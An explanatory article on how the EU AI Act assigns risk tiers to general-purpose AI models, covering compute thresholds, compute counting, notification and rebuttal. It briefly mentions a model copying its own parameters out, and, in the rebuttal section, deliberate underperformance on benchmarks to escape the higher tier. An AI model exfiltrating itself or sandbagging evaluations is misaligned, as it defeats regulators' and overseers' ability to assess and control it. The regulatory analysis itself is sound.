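# Who decides an AI model's risk tier: designation, self-classification and rebuttal

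## What risk tiers for AI models are and who can assign them

Some laws and company policies sort AI models into risk tiers, each with a defined set of duties or safeguards. A low tier may require little more than paperwork from the developer, while a high tier can require safety tests, protection against theft and reports to a regulator. Anyone about to release a new model therefore needs to know its tier and who can assign it. This may be the developer or a public authority, and often the developer classifies the model first and the authority can correct the classification afterwards.

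The most elaborate example is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which has two tiers for models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises them through its AI Office. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with models in the higher tier. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI), the lawyer Andreas Mätzler infers that the office expected companies to have checked the criteria for both tiers themselves by then. Mätzler's firm represents such companies, so he writes from their side, but his inference fits the law, which has companies classify their own models before the regulator asks questions.

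### Models, compute and providers

An AI model is, roughly, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights, and people often use that word for all of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so publishing the weights is a bigger step than letting customers send questions to a model kept on the developer's servers.

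Regulators have found it useful to measure a model's training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so a regulator can set one limit instead of separate limits for size and data. The Commission takes 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a lot of data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about a hundred times as much, or 10^25 FLOP. A smaller model could reach the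 same total if it were trained on more data.

The AI Act's tiers cover only general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The Commission concluded that it could not define how wide the range must be by listing tasks, so it set an indicative criterion instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from a text prompt. The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities. Image and video generators are narrower, but the Commission thinks they are flexible enough to include.

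The guidelines allow for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets the criterion, because it produces text and its compute is ten times the limit. But if transcription is all it does well, it is not a general-purpose AI model and falls outside both tiers. The European Commission reasons the same way about a model that only reads text aloud, a music generator that sings lyrics, and a sound-effects model whose speech becomes incoherent within a brief conversation. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as a general-purpose AI model if, exceptionally, it is general and competent across many tasks.

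Training compute is therefore the initial test, and a judgement about ability decides the unusual cases. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for either generality or capability, and may later take benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into account. It proposed a different compute figure in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its reference models were unrepresentative of what the law should cover. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models with less than 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

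The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it. Placing a model on the market includes offering it for download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. An employer that buys its staff licences for somebody else's model is not a provider. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant.

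Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models used only inside a company may still fall under the Act. According to the European Commission's FAQ, internal use is enough if the model is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others on the EU market, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. Models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research are out of scope.

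### The two tiers of the AI Act

The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, and its duties are mostly about information. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires a provider to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

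The Act's higher tier is for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale, and can significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the bar is relative, and the Commission expects it to move as models improve. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the kinds of large-scale harm covered, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

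A provider in this tier keeps all the duties of the lower one and must notify the Commission of its model. Article 55 then adds four more duties, which the European Commission sets out as follows:

- **Model evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things, and the provider has to document it.
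- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must look for systemic risks at the level of the whole EU, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it, and reduce them.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. The Commission counts serious security breaches here, including the theft of a model's parameters and a case in which a model copies its own parameters out.
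- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Commission expects risk assessment and mitigation to start with the main training run and continue for as long as the model exists. This seems to be the main difference between the tiers. A small team could probably write the lower tier's documents, but the higher tier requires an ongoing safety and security operation.

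Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025 with a chapter that applies only to systemic-risk models. A provider that uses its own method must explain to the Commission why it is adequate. Following a European technical standard would in principle give stronger legal protection, because it creates a presumption of compliance. But the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps updated.

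The tier also determines whether open release reduces a provider's duties. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, take no payment for it, and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. According to the European Commission's answers on the guidelines, none of these exemptions covers a systemic-risk model, so a developer who publishes the weights of one has the full list of duties, including protecting the model's security.

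The AI Act also has a better-known set of risk classes, which apply to AI systems rather than models. A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels: unacceptable risk (banned), high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. A system's class depends mainly on its use, whereas a model's tier depends mainly on its capabilities. Software that sorts job applications is a high-risk system whichever model it uses, and that model may be in the higher tier, the lower tier or neither.

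### Three ways to assign a tier

A model can get into a tier by legal presumption, by official designation or by self-classification.

A legal presumption assigns a tier based on an easily measured fact, and the tier applies until somebody shows that it shouldn't. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, without an official having to decide first. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may attach a rebuttal, a substantiated argument that the model should not be in the higher tier despite reaching the threshold, and must supply the evidence for it.

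Designation is a decision by an authority about a particular model. The European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk tier on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned notice from a scientific panel of independent experts. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *Article 52* has no express rule on the burden of proof at this stage, but in practice the Commission has to make the case because it has to apply the criteria. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, for which it must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

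Under self-classification, the developer decides which tier its model belongs to. AI companies do this under their own safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Some laws outside the EU also rely on self-classification.

| | Legal presumption | Official designation | Self-classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, alone or after an alert from the scientific panel | The developer |
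| Who carries the burden of proof | The provider, if it wants to leave the tier | The Commission at first; the provider, if it seeks reassessment | In practice, whoever doubts the developer's choice |
| Who can overrule | The Commission, by rejecting the provider's arguments | The Commission, by changing its mind on reassessment | Under a law, the body that enforces it; under a company policy, only the company |

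The three mechanisms in the table overlap. The presumption depends on self-reporting, because the provider adds up the compute and tells the Commission. If the provider doesn't report and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider for failing to report.

The AI Act also leaves a good deal of classification to companies. The European Commission does not expect providers to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company whose model is near the 10^23 threshold decides for itself whether the model is general-purpose, and a company whose model is well above that threshold but below 10^25 treats it as lower-tier unless the Commission designates it. The Commission may never have to decide the tier of these models. Requests for information, like those of August 2026, are one way the AI Office can check whether companies classified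 their models correctly.

### When the duties apply

The duties for both tiers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers under these rules, and the AI Office said it would treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

Enforcement started on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In July 2026, the EU had amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the start dates for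 model duties or their enforcement.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2027 deadline can also apply to models launched later, because the European Commission treats everything that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which builds a model's general abilities) as a single model. If a company takes a model from early 2025, trains it further and launches it in late 2026 under a new name, it can still count as the old model under the Commission's reading. Outsiders often cannot tell from the launch date whether the duties have started, because working that out may require training details that the company has not published.

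## How a provider counts training compute and notifies the Commission

The 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51(2) of the AI Act and the duty to notify the Commission under Article 52(1) both depend on a model's training compute. The provider works out this figure itself, and usually has to do so before the model has been trained.

### When to notify, and with what

The two-week deadline nearly always starts when the provider learns that its model will reach the threshold, because a company must set aside computing resources for a large training run in advance. Providers can therefore know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, according to recital 112 in the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 112*). Early notice matters especially for models that a company plans to release openly, since some of the measures the Act requires may be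 harder to carry out after release.

The Commission's guidelines move the date earlier still. Providers plan the large pre-training run and allocate chips to it before it begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute by then too. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts. If it is below, the provider must track its actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or is going to.

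Suppose a company settles its plan on 1 March, estimates 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and starts training in May. On the Commission's reading, it has to notify by 15 March, before there is a model to test.

It is less clear how sure a provider must be that a model will reach the threshold. Under the guidelines, notice may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach it, which leaves room for argument about a run that the provider might cut short or extend. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed that the duty should start when a provider commits resources to pre-training, and called for a clearer account of what counts as reasonable certainty. The guidelines use much the same timing but give no probability or other test for how sure the provider must be.

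When the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, some companies were already training or planning models. If they intended to launch a systemic-risk model after that date, the European Commission expected a notification within two weeks of 2 August.

The notification has to contain enough information to show that the model meets the requirement. For the European Commission, this means two things in particular:

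- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations where it lacked precise information.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers send all this, along with any rebuttal, through EU SEND, a secure document platform.

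Only compute can trigger this duty at present. The guidelines recognise just two triggers: passing 10^25 FLOP and making a large enough modification to somebody else's systemic-risk model. The Commission can add others by delegated act, a measure that changes parts of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. Article 52(1) could be read more broadly, since it refers to high-impact capabilities in general, which might cover a model that matches the best ones but was trained with little compute. Under the guidelines, though, a company whose 8 × 10^24 FLOP model equals the leaders on every benchmark does not have to report it, and the Commission would have to find that model by other means.

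### What counts as training compute

The Act's text does not list what to include in the count. Its preamble mentions activities and methods meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that a model or other software produces). An annex to the Commission's guidelines gives the details. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines regularly and may amend or withdraw them, but its publication page lists only the version of 18 July 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide that covers the Commission's AI Act guidance up to July 2026, lists no later guidelines on general-purpose models either.

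The annex uses "training compute" in two senses, so the same model can have two different correct figures. For the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP test, it counts cumulative training compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

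The European Commission considers an exhaustive list impossible because training methods change so quickly, but it gives examples:

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, including samples the company throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the company merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
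| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from another model's outputs | No |
| Training helper models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
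| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Leaving out evaluations is sensible. If safety tests counted, a company just under the threshold could stay there by testing less. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) wanted counting rules that don't discourage responsible risk management, are hard to game, and work the same way across companies. The annex does less well on the last two.

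Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the company discards the results, it doesn't have to count that compute. A company that discards 99 of every 100 samples could probably describe some of that work as either selecting samples or a failed experiment.

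### Two ways to estimate the total

A provider can use any estimation method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. It must document its assumptions. The guidelines describe two approaches.

The hardware-based approach starts from the chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The provider multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed they achieved (U):

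C = N × L × H × U

In one of the guidelines' examples, an image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the chips ran at half that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a company can't reduce its total by training at lower precision.

The result depends heavily on U, the percentage utilisation, which the company has to guess before training. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running for 30 days, would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations at 50 percent utilisation. At 38 percent they would perform 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

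The architecture-based approach counts the operations that the model's design requires. During training, a model processes data in a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The provider multiplies the number of these full passes by the operations in each. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), there is a shortcut:

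C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Take an invented Model X, with 120 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider can do this calculation once it has chosen the model's size and the amount of data. Model X is about 30 percent above the threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission and would report 1.3 × 10^25.

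The permitted error matters most for models near the threshold. A company could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that turns out to need 1.04 × 10^25, and still be within the permitted 30 percent. The guidelines base the duty to notify before training on the estimate, not on the top of its error range, so this company would not have to notify at the start, but it would have to notice during training that its estimate was too low.

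### Later training by the same provider

Model Y, also hypothetical, has 100 billion parameters and trains on 16 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its pre-training uses 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4 percent below the threshold. Its provider then uses another 6 × 10^23 FLOP on further training to improve it. This is only about 6 percent of the total, but it brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the model into the higher tier.

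When the provider must notify depends on when it planned the extra training. If it budgeted for that training from the start, its estimate before pre-training should have come to 1.02 × 10^25, and the two weeks ran from that estimate. If it decided on the extra training a year after launch, the two weeks run from that decision. The notification will look a little odd in either case, because the total rounds to 1.0 × 10^25 at two significant figures, which is exactly the threshold, and the law requires more than that.

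All versions from one pre-training run count as a single model, even if the provider sells an improved version as a new model or others develop a version on the provider's behalf. The European Commission notes that companies constantly make small changes to models already on the market, and also retrain them more heavily and rename them. It found it hard to say which changes should create a new model while understanding of the technology is still developing, so it chose the broad rule to give companies legal certainty.

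In the version the Commission put out for consultation in April 2025, a provider's own modification could create a new model, as the law firm Orrick shows in *EU Commission* (2025), but in the final text it never does.

The rule is convenient for providers in some ways, because they keep one set of technical documentation up to date for the whole family of versions and can continue an existing risk assessment instead of starting again with every release. But every version in the family also has the same tier. If Model X's provider makes a compressed version that runs on cheaper hardware, that version is still Model X and stays in the higher tier, even if it has lost some ability.

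### When another company modifies the model

The one-model rule covers only the provider's own work. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

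For Model X, a third of the training compute is about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as training it on another 6 trillion tokens. That is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning and adaptation will not meet. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet it today and expects more to do so as companies use more compute on them.

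The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. Modest changes to large models would exceed a fixed limit, while drastic changes to small models would stay below it.

The modifying company often won't know the original figure. Providers must include their computational resources in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the Commission's summary of what they must give to companies that build on the model does not mention compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a systemic-risk model like Model X, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for a model in the lower tier.

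Before its later training, Model Y has used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and is a lower-tier model. The limit for a company modifying it at that stage is a third of that compute, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate Model Y's compute, its limit is about a hundred times lower. If the parameter and token counts are public, though, the company can calculate an estimate from them and has no excuse for using the substitute limit.

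A modifier that becomes a provider must document only the modification, including the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety and security duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

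There seems to be a gap between the one-third rule and the 10^25 threshold. Suppose Model Y's provider stops at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another company then does the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP of later training. The total is still 1.02 × 10^25. But the second company has added only about 6 percent to the original compute, so it is not a provider under the criterion, and the original provider never crossed the threshold, so apparently neither has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the criterion is only indicative, or it could designate the model without a notification.

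It can be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an API and the original provider keeps the weights on its own servers. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The Commission could have measured the change in the model instead of the compute used to make it. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published a set of expert studies that includes a framework for recognising new models by changes in their behaviour. An advantage of a compute rule is that a company can check it before starting work.

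### Where the count becomes unreliable

The formula for Models X and Y works for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so counting all of them overstates the compute. For example, a model with 600 billion parameters might use 40 billion of them on each token and train on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters, which is well above the threshold, and 3.6 × 10^24 with only the active ones, which is well below it.

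The active parameters are the better choice here, because the guidelines' general method counts the operations actually performed in each pass. But the guidelines define the shortcut in terms of total parameters, limit it to some dense models, and describe none of their eight worked examples as a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues list complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute and see a need for standard methods. For now, two careful companies could probably report rather different figures for similar models.

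Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count, and the annex has no separate rule for it. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Suppose Model Y's provider uses its extra compute this way. The model first generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts. This requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider then trains the model on the best 500 billion tokens, at the full six operations per parameter per token, which takes another 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

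Model Y passes the threshold if the company counts both parts, but if it counts only the tokens it trained on, the total is 9.9 × 10^24 and it has nothing to notify. The general rule and the example of the 100 samples both suggest that the discarded attempts count. The compute for training a reward model does not count, but the annex doesn't specify whether the compute for running it does. As companies put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, whether a model passes the threshold will depend on these choices more often.

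Distillation lets a company benefit from a huge training run without counting it. Suppose a company uses Model X to generate 2 trillion tokens, then trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 1.2 × 10^23, for a total of 6 × 10^23, or 6 percent of the threshold. The 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Model X does not count, although much of what the small model can do comes from that training. If the company makes the tokens public, the compute used to generate them seems not to count either. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but the exclusion as written has no exception for a company that published the data itself.

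It is also unclear whether the small model counts as a separate model when Model X's own provider makes it. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next, and they treat everything the provider develops from the original pre-training run as the same model. If that includes the small model, it is in the higher tier from the start. But the rule that excludes the parent model's compute would have little purpose within one company unless the small model could have its own compute count. A provider in this position would do well to ask the AI Office.

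Some of a model's ability comes from compute that the threshold doesn't count. A model can often do better if it spends longer on each question, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the compute thresholds it compares, including the EU's, attaches a duty to this use of compute. The paper also draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute to run the model. The EU guidelines deal with part of this by counting the earlier training of any weights a company reuses, but running a finished model for longer adds nothing to its count. Better counting would not settle whether 10^25 is still the right threshold.

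*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU relies on what companies report and has no independent technical way to confirm that the compute figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed all the relevant training runs. The Commission can demand documents and compare the provider's chip records with the size of the model and its data, which should expose a large understatement. A company that reports 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.02 × 10^25 would be much harder to catch, because the error is about 5 percent and the guidelines allow 30.

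## How a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can still be mediocre, for instance because its provider trained it inefficiently or competitors have overtaken it using far more compute. According to *Training compute thresholds*, the current threshold captures earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk. Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets providers of such models contest their place in the higher tier by submitting a rebuttal, which the Commission accepts or rejects.

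### Filing the rebuttal

The provider files the rebuttal with the notification, so it has the same two weeks for both. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, the provider needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". A company that substantially modifies another provider's systemic-risk model can use the same procedure, because its duty to notify also comes from a presumption.

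Article 52 has no stage after notification for submitting arguments, so a provider that notifies first and prepares its case afterwards may be too late. If a provider doesn't notify at all, the Commission can designate its model on finding out. On the wording of the Act, that provider has missed its chance to file a rebuttal and also has no right to request a reassessment after six months, because that right covers only models that the Commission designated using the criteria in Annex XIII.

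Suppose the provider of Model X, the hypothetical model with an estimated training compute of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, has to notify by 15 March and starts a 90-day training run on 1 May. The provider expects Model X to score well below the best models, but its rebuttal has to consist of forecasts because training will not have started when it notifies.

### How strong the evidence must be

The provider must produce the evidence. According to its guidelines, the European Commission then assesses whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 does not contain the word "manifestly", but a similar rule in the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, does, and EU judges have already interpreted that rule.

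If the doubt must be manifest, close calls go against the provider, even though "calling into question" a presumption sounds easier than proving something. A provider could meet this standard if its model were far behind the leaders on almost every test. It probably could not if the model were a few points behind on some tests and ahead on others, even if a neutral expert thought the model was slightly more likely than not to be below the frontier (the level of the most advanced models).

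Article 52(3) also requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has been unable to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risks. So if the evidence leaves the Commission unsure, the model stays in the higher tier.

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but still poses no systemic risk. The guidelines use the "manifestly" test only for arguments about capabilities. They give no separate standard for a provider that concedes its model's capabilities. That provider is left with the Act's requirement to "demonstrate" that the model, which thousands of other companies might build on, does not present systemic risks.

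### Arguing that the model is behind the frontier

The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that shows its model does not match the most advanced models has therefore also shown that the model presents no systemic risk in the legal sense, and the provider doesn't have to discuss bioweapons or cyberattacks.

The European Commission wants such a provider to submit what it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It "strongly" advises providers to add anything else that may affect capabilities:

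- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the company selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it is expected to use and how much text it can take in at once.

A forecast usually comes from a scaling analysis, in which the company trains several small models with increasing amounts of compute, fits a curve to their scores and extends it to the compute planned for the full model. According to *Training compute thresholds*, compute is a usable predictor of performance averaged over many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on a single task. Training after the main run can also greatly improve particular skills with little extra compute. The paper adds that information available before training may be of limited value for judging a model's risks.

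For Model X, then, an average over several tests would be more persuasive than a forecast for any one of them. Neither the Act nor the guidelines prescribe a formula, but *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into one number. It sets the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences among models. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached a threshold derived from a chosen reference model. To save effort, a model that did badly on individual benchmarks would not need to take the rest.

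The authors illustrated the method with more than 30 models and four existing tests, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Model X's provider could submit something similar. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Test | Weight | Best models in March | Model X (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.3 | 85 | 62 |
| Science | 0.3 | 80 | 48 |
| Mathematics | 0.2 | 90 | 70 |
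| Programming | 0.2 | 75 | 40 |
| **Weighted score** | | **82.5** | **55.0** |

If the forecast could be wrong by 10 points, Model X would score at most 65, still 17.5 points behind. A gap that remains after allowing for the provider's own error margin looks like the sort of evidence that could "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

But the result depends on which models are used for comparison. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an illustrative reference and left the real choice to the enforcement authority. If an older model like that scored 50 on the invented scale, Model X would be above the threshold. The guidelines rule out a reference that old, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. They don't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or how close to them a model has to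 be. *Training compute thresholds* recommends using compute limits to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. A model ranked fifteenth would be in the higher tier if the Commission counted the top 20, but not if it counted only the top five.

It is also unclear whether a model must match the leading models overall or only in one field. Suppose Model X were forecast to score 92 in mathematics, with its other scores unchanged. Its weighted score would rise only to 59.4, but it would be ahead of the best models in mathematics. That kind of strength is hard to see in an average, and the Commission might reasonably care about it if the field were programming or biology.

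The date of the comparison matters for a model that is not finished yet. Model X may not launch until the autumn, and competitors will probably have released something better by then. But the guidelines refer to the time of notification, so the provider has to compare the finished Model X with the best models of March, which is a harder test than a comparison with the best models at launch.

The Commission will also look at how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and how strongly that compute suggests that it is among the leading models. Model X exceeds the threshold by only 30 percent. If the largest models had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Model X would have used less than 3 percent of that, which fits the provider's claim that it is behind. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the same weak forecast would have to explain more.

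Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a company trying to rebut the presumption of systemic risk wants low ones, and it controls the tests. It could use weak prompts, leave out tools, or train the model to do badly on the relevant questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against deliberate underperformance, a standard testing procedure, and an update of the benchmarks every six months. They acknowledge that their method is hard to interpret and only as general as the tests in it, and they leave open whether it is suitable for legal classification. The Commission has not adopted it, so for now each provider designs its own evidence.

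### Arguing that an advanced model poses no systemic risk

A provider can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk when it is as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission accepts that such models may exist, but it does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for the argument. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can use the safeguards to meet its duties under Article 55, which still apply.

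There are good reasons for this rule. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The provider can also weaken the safeguards later, perhaps because customers complain that the model refuses too much. A claim that safeguards work well also needs testing, which the higher tier requires. If a provider could leave the tier by showing that its model had passed adversarial tests, it would no longer have to run such tests on the next version. Almost every developer of an advanced model has some safeguards, so without the rule almost all of them could file a rebuttal.

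However, a drawback of the rule is that it puts a company that spends heavily on safety in the same tier as one that spends nothing, although the first should find the duties easier to meet. The rule's legal basis is also less obvious than the policy reason for it. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics" and does not mention safeguards. A filter that runs on the company's servers is clearly separate from the model, but a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, trained into its weights, could plausibly be one of the model's characteristics.

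Removing training data is even harder to classify. Suppose a company deletes virology papers so that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen. The deletion looks like a safeguard because its purpose is safety, but the guidelines list data selection among the facts relevant to a model's capabilities. The most sensible distinction is probably between a model that can't do something and one that can but refuses. Under that distinction, the deletion would be admissible evidence, though it might not help much if the model were still among the best at programming.

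With safeguards excluded, it is hard to think of a model whose provider would win with this argument, and the guidelines give no example. Perhaps the best candidate is a video generator trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It might be the most advanced model of its kind and still be useless for writing malicious code or planning a chemical attack, because it produces only video. Its provider would still have to address the risk of large-scale manipulation through fake footage. A provider that plans to sell its model to only a few customers could argue that any harm would stay small, but the Commission might treat restricted access as another safeguard.

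Another possibility is to argue that the model adds little to risks that already exist. This depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three readings:

- A whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, because older models pose them too.
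- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.
- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Ordinary text generation would then be enough, and large-scale discrimination or false information could count as systemic risks.

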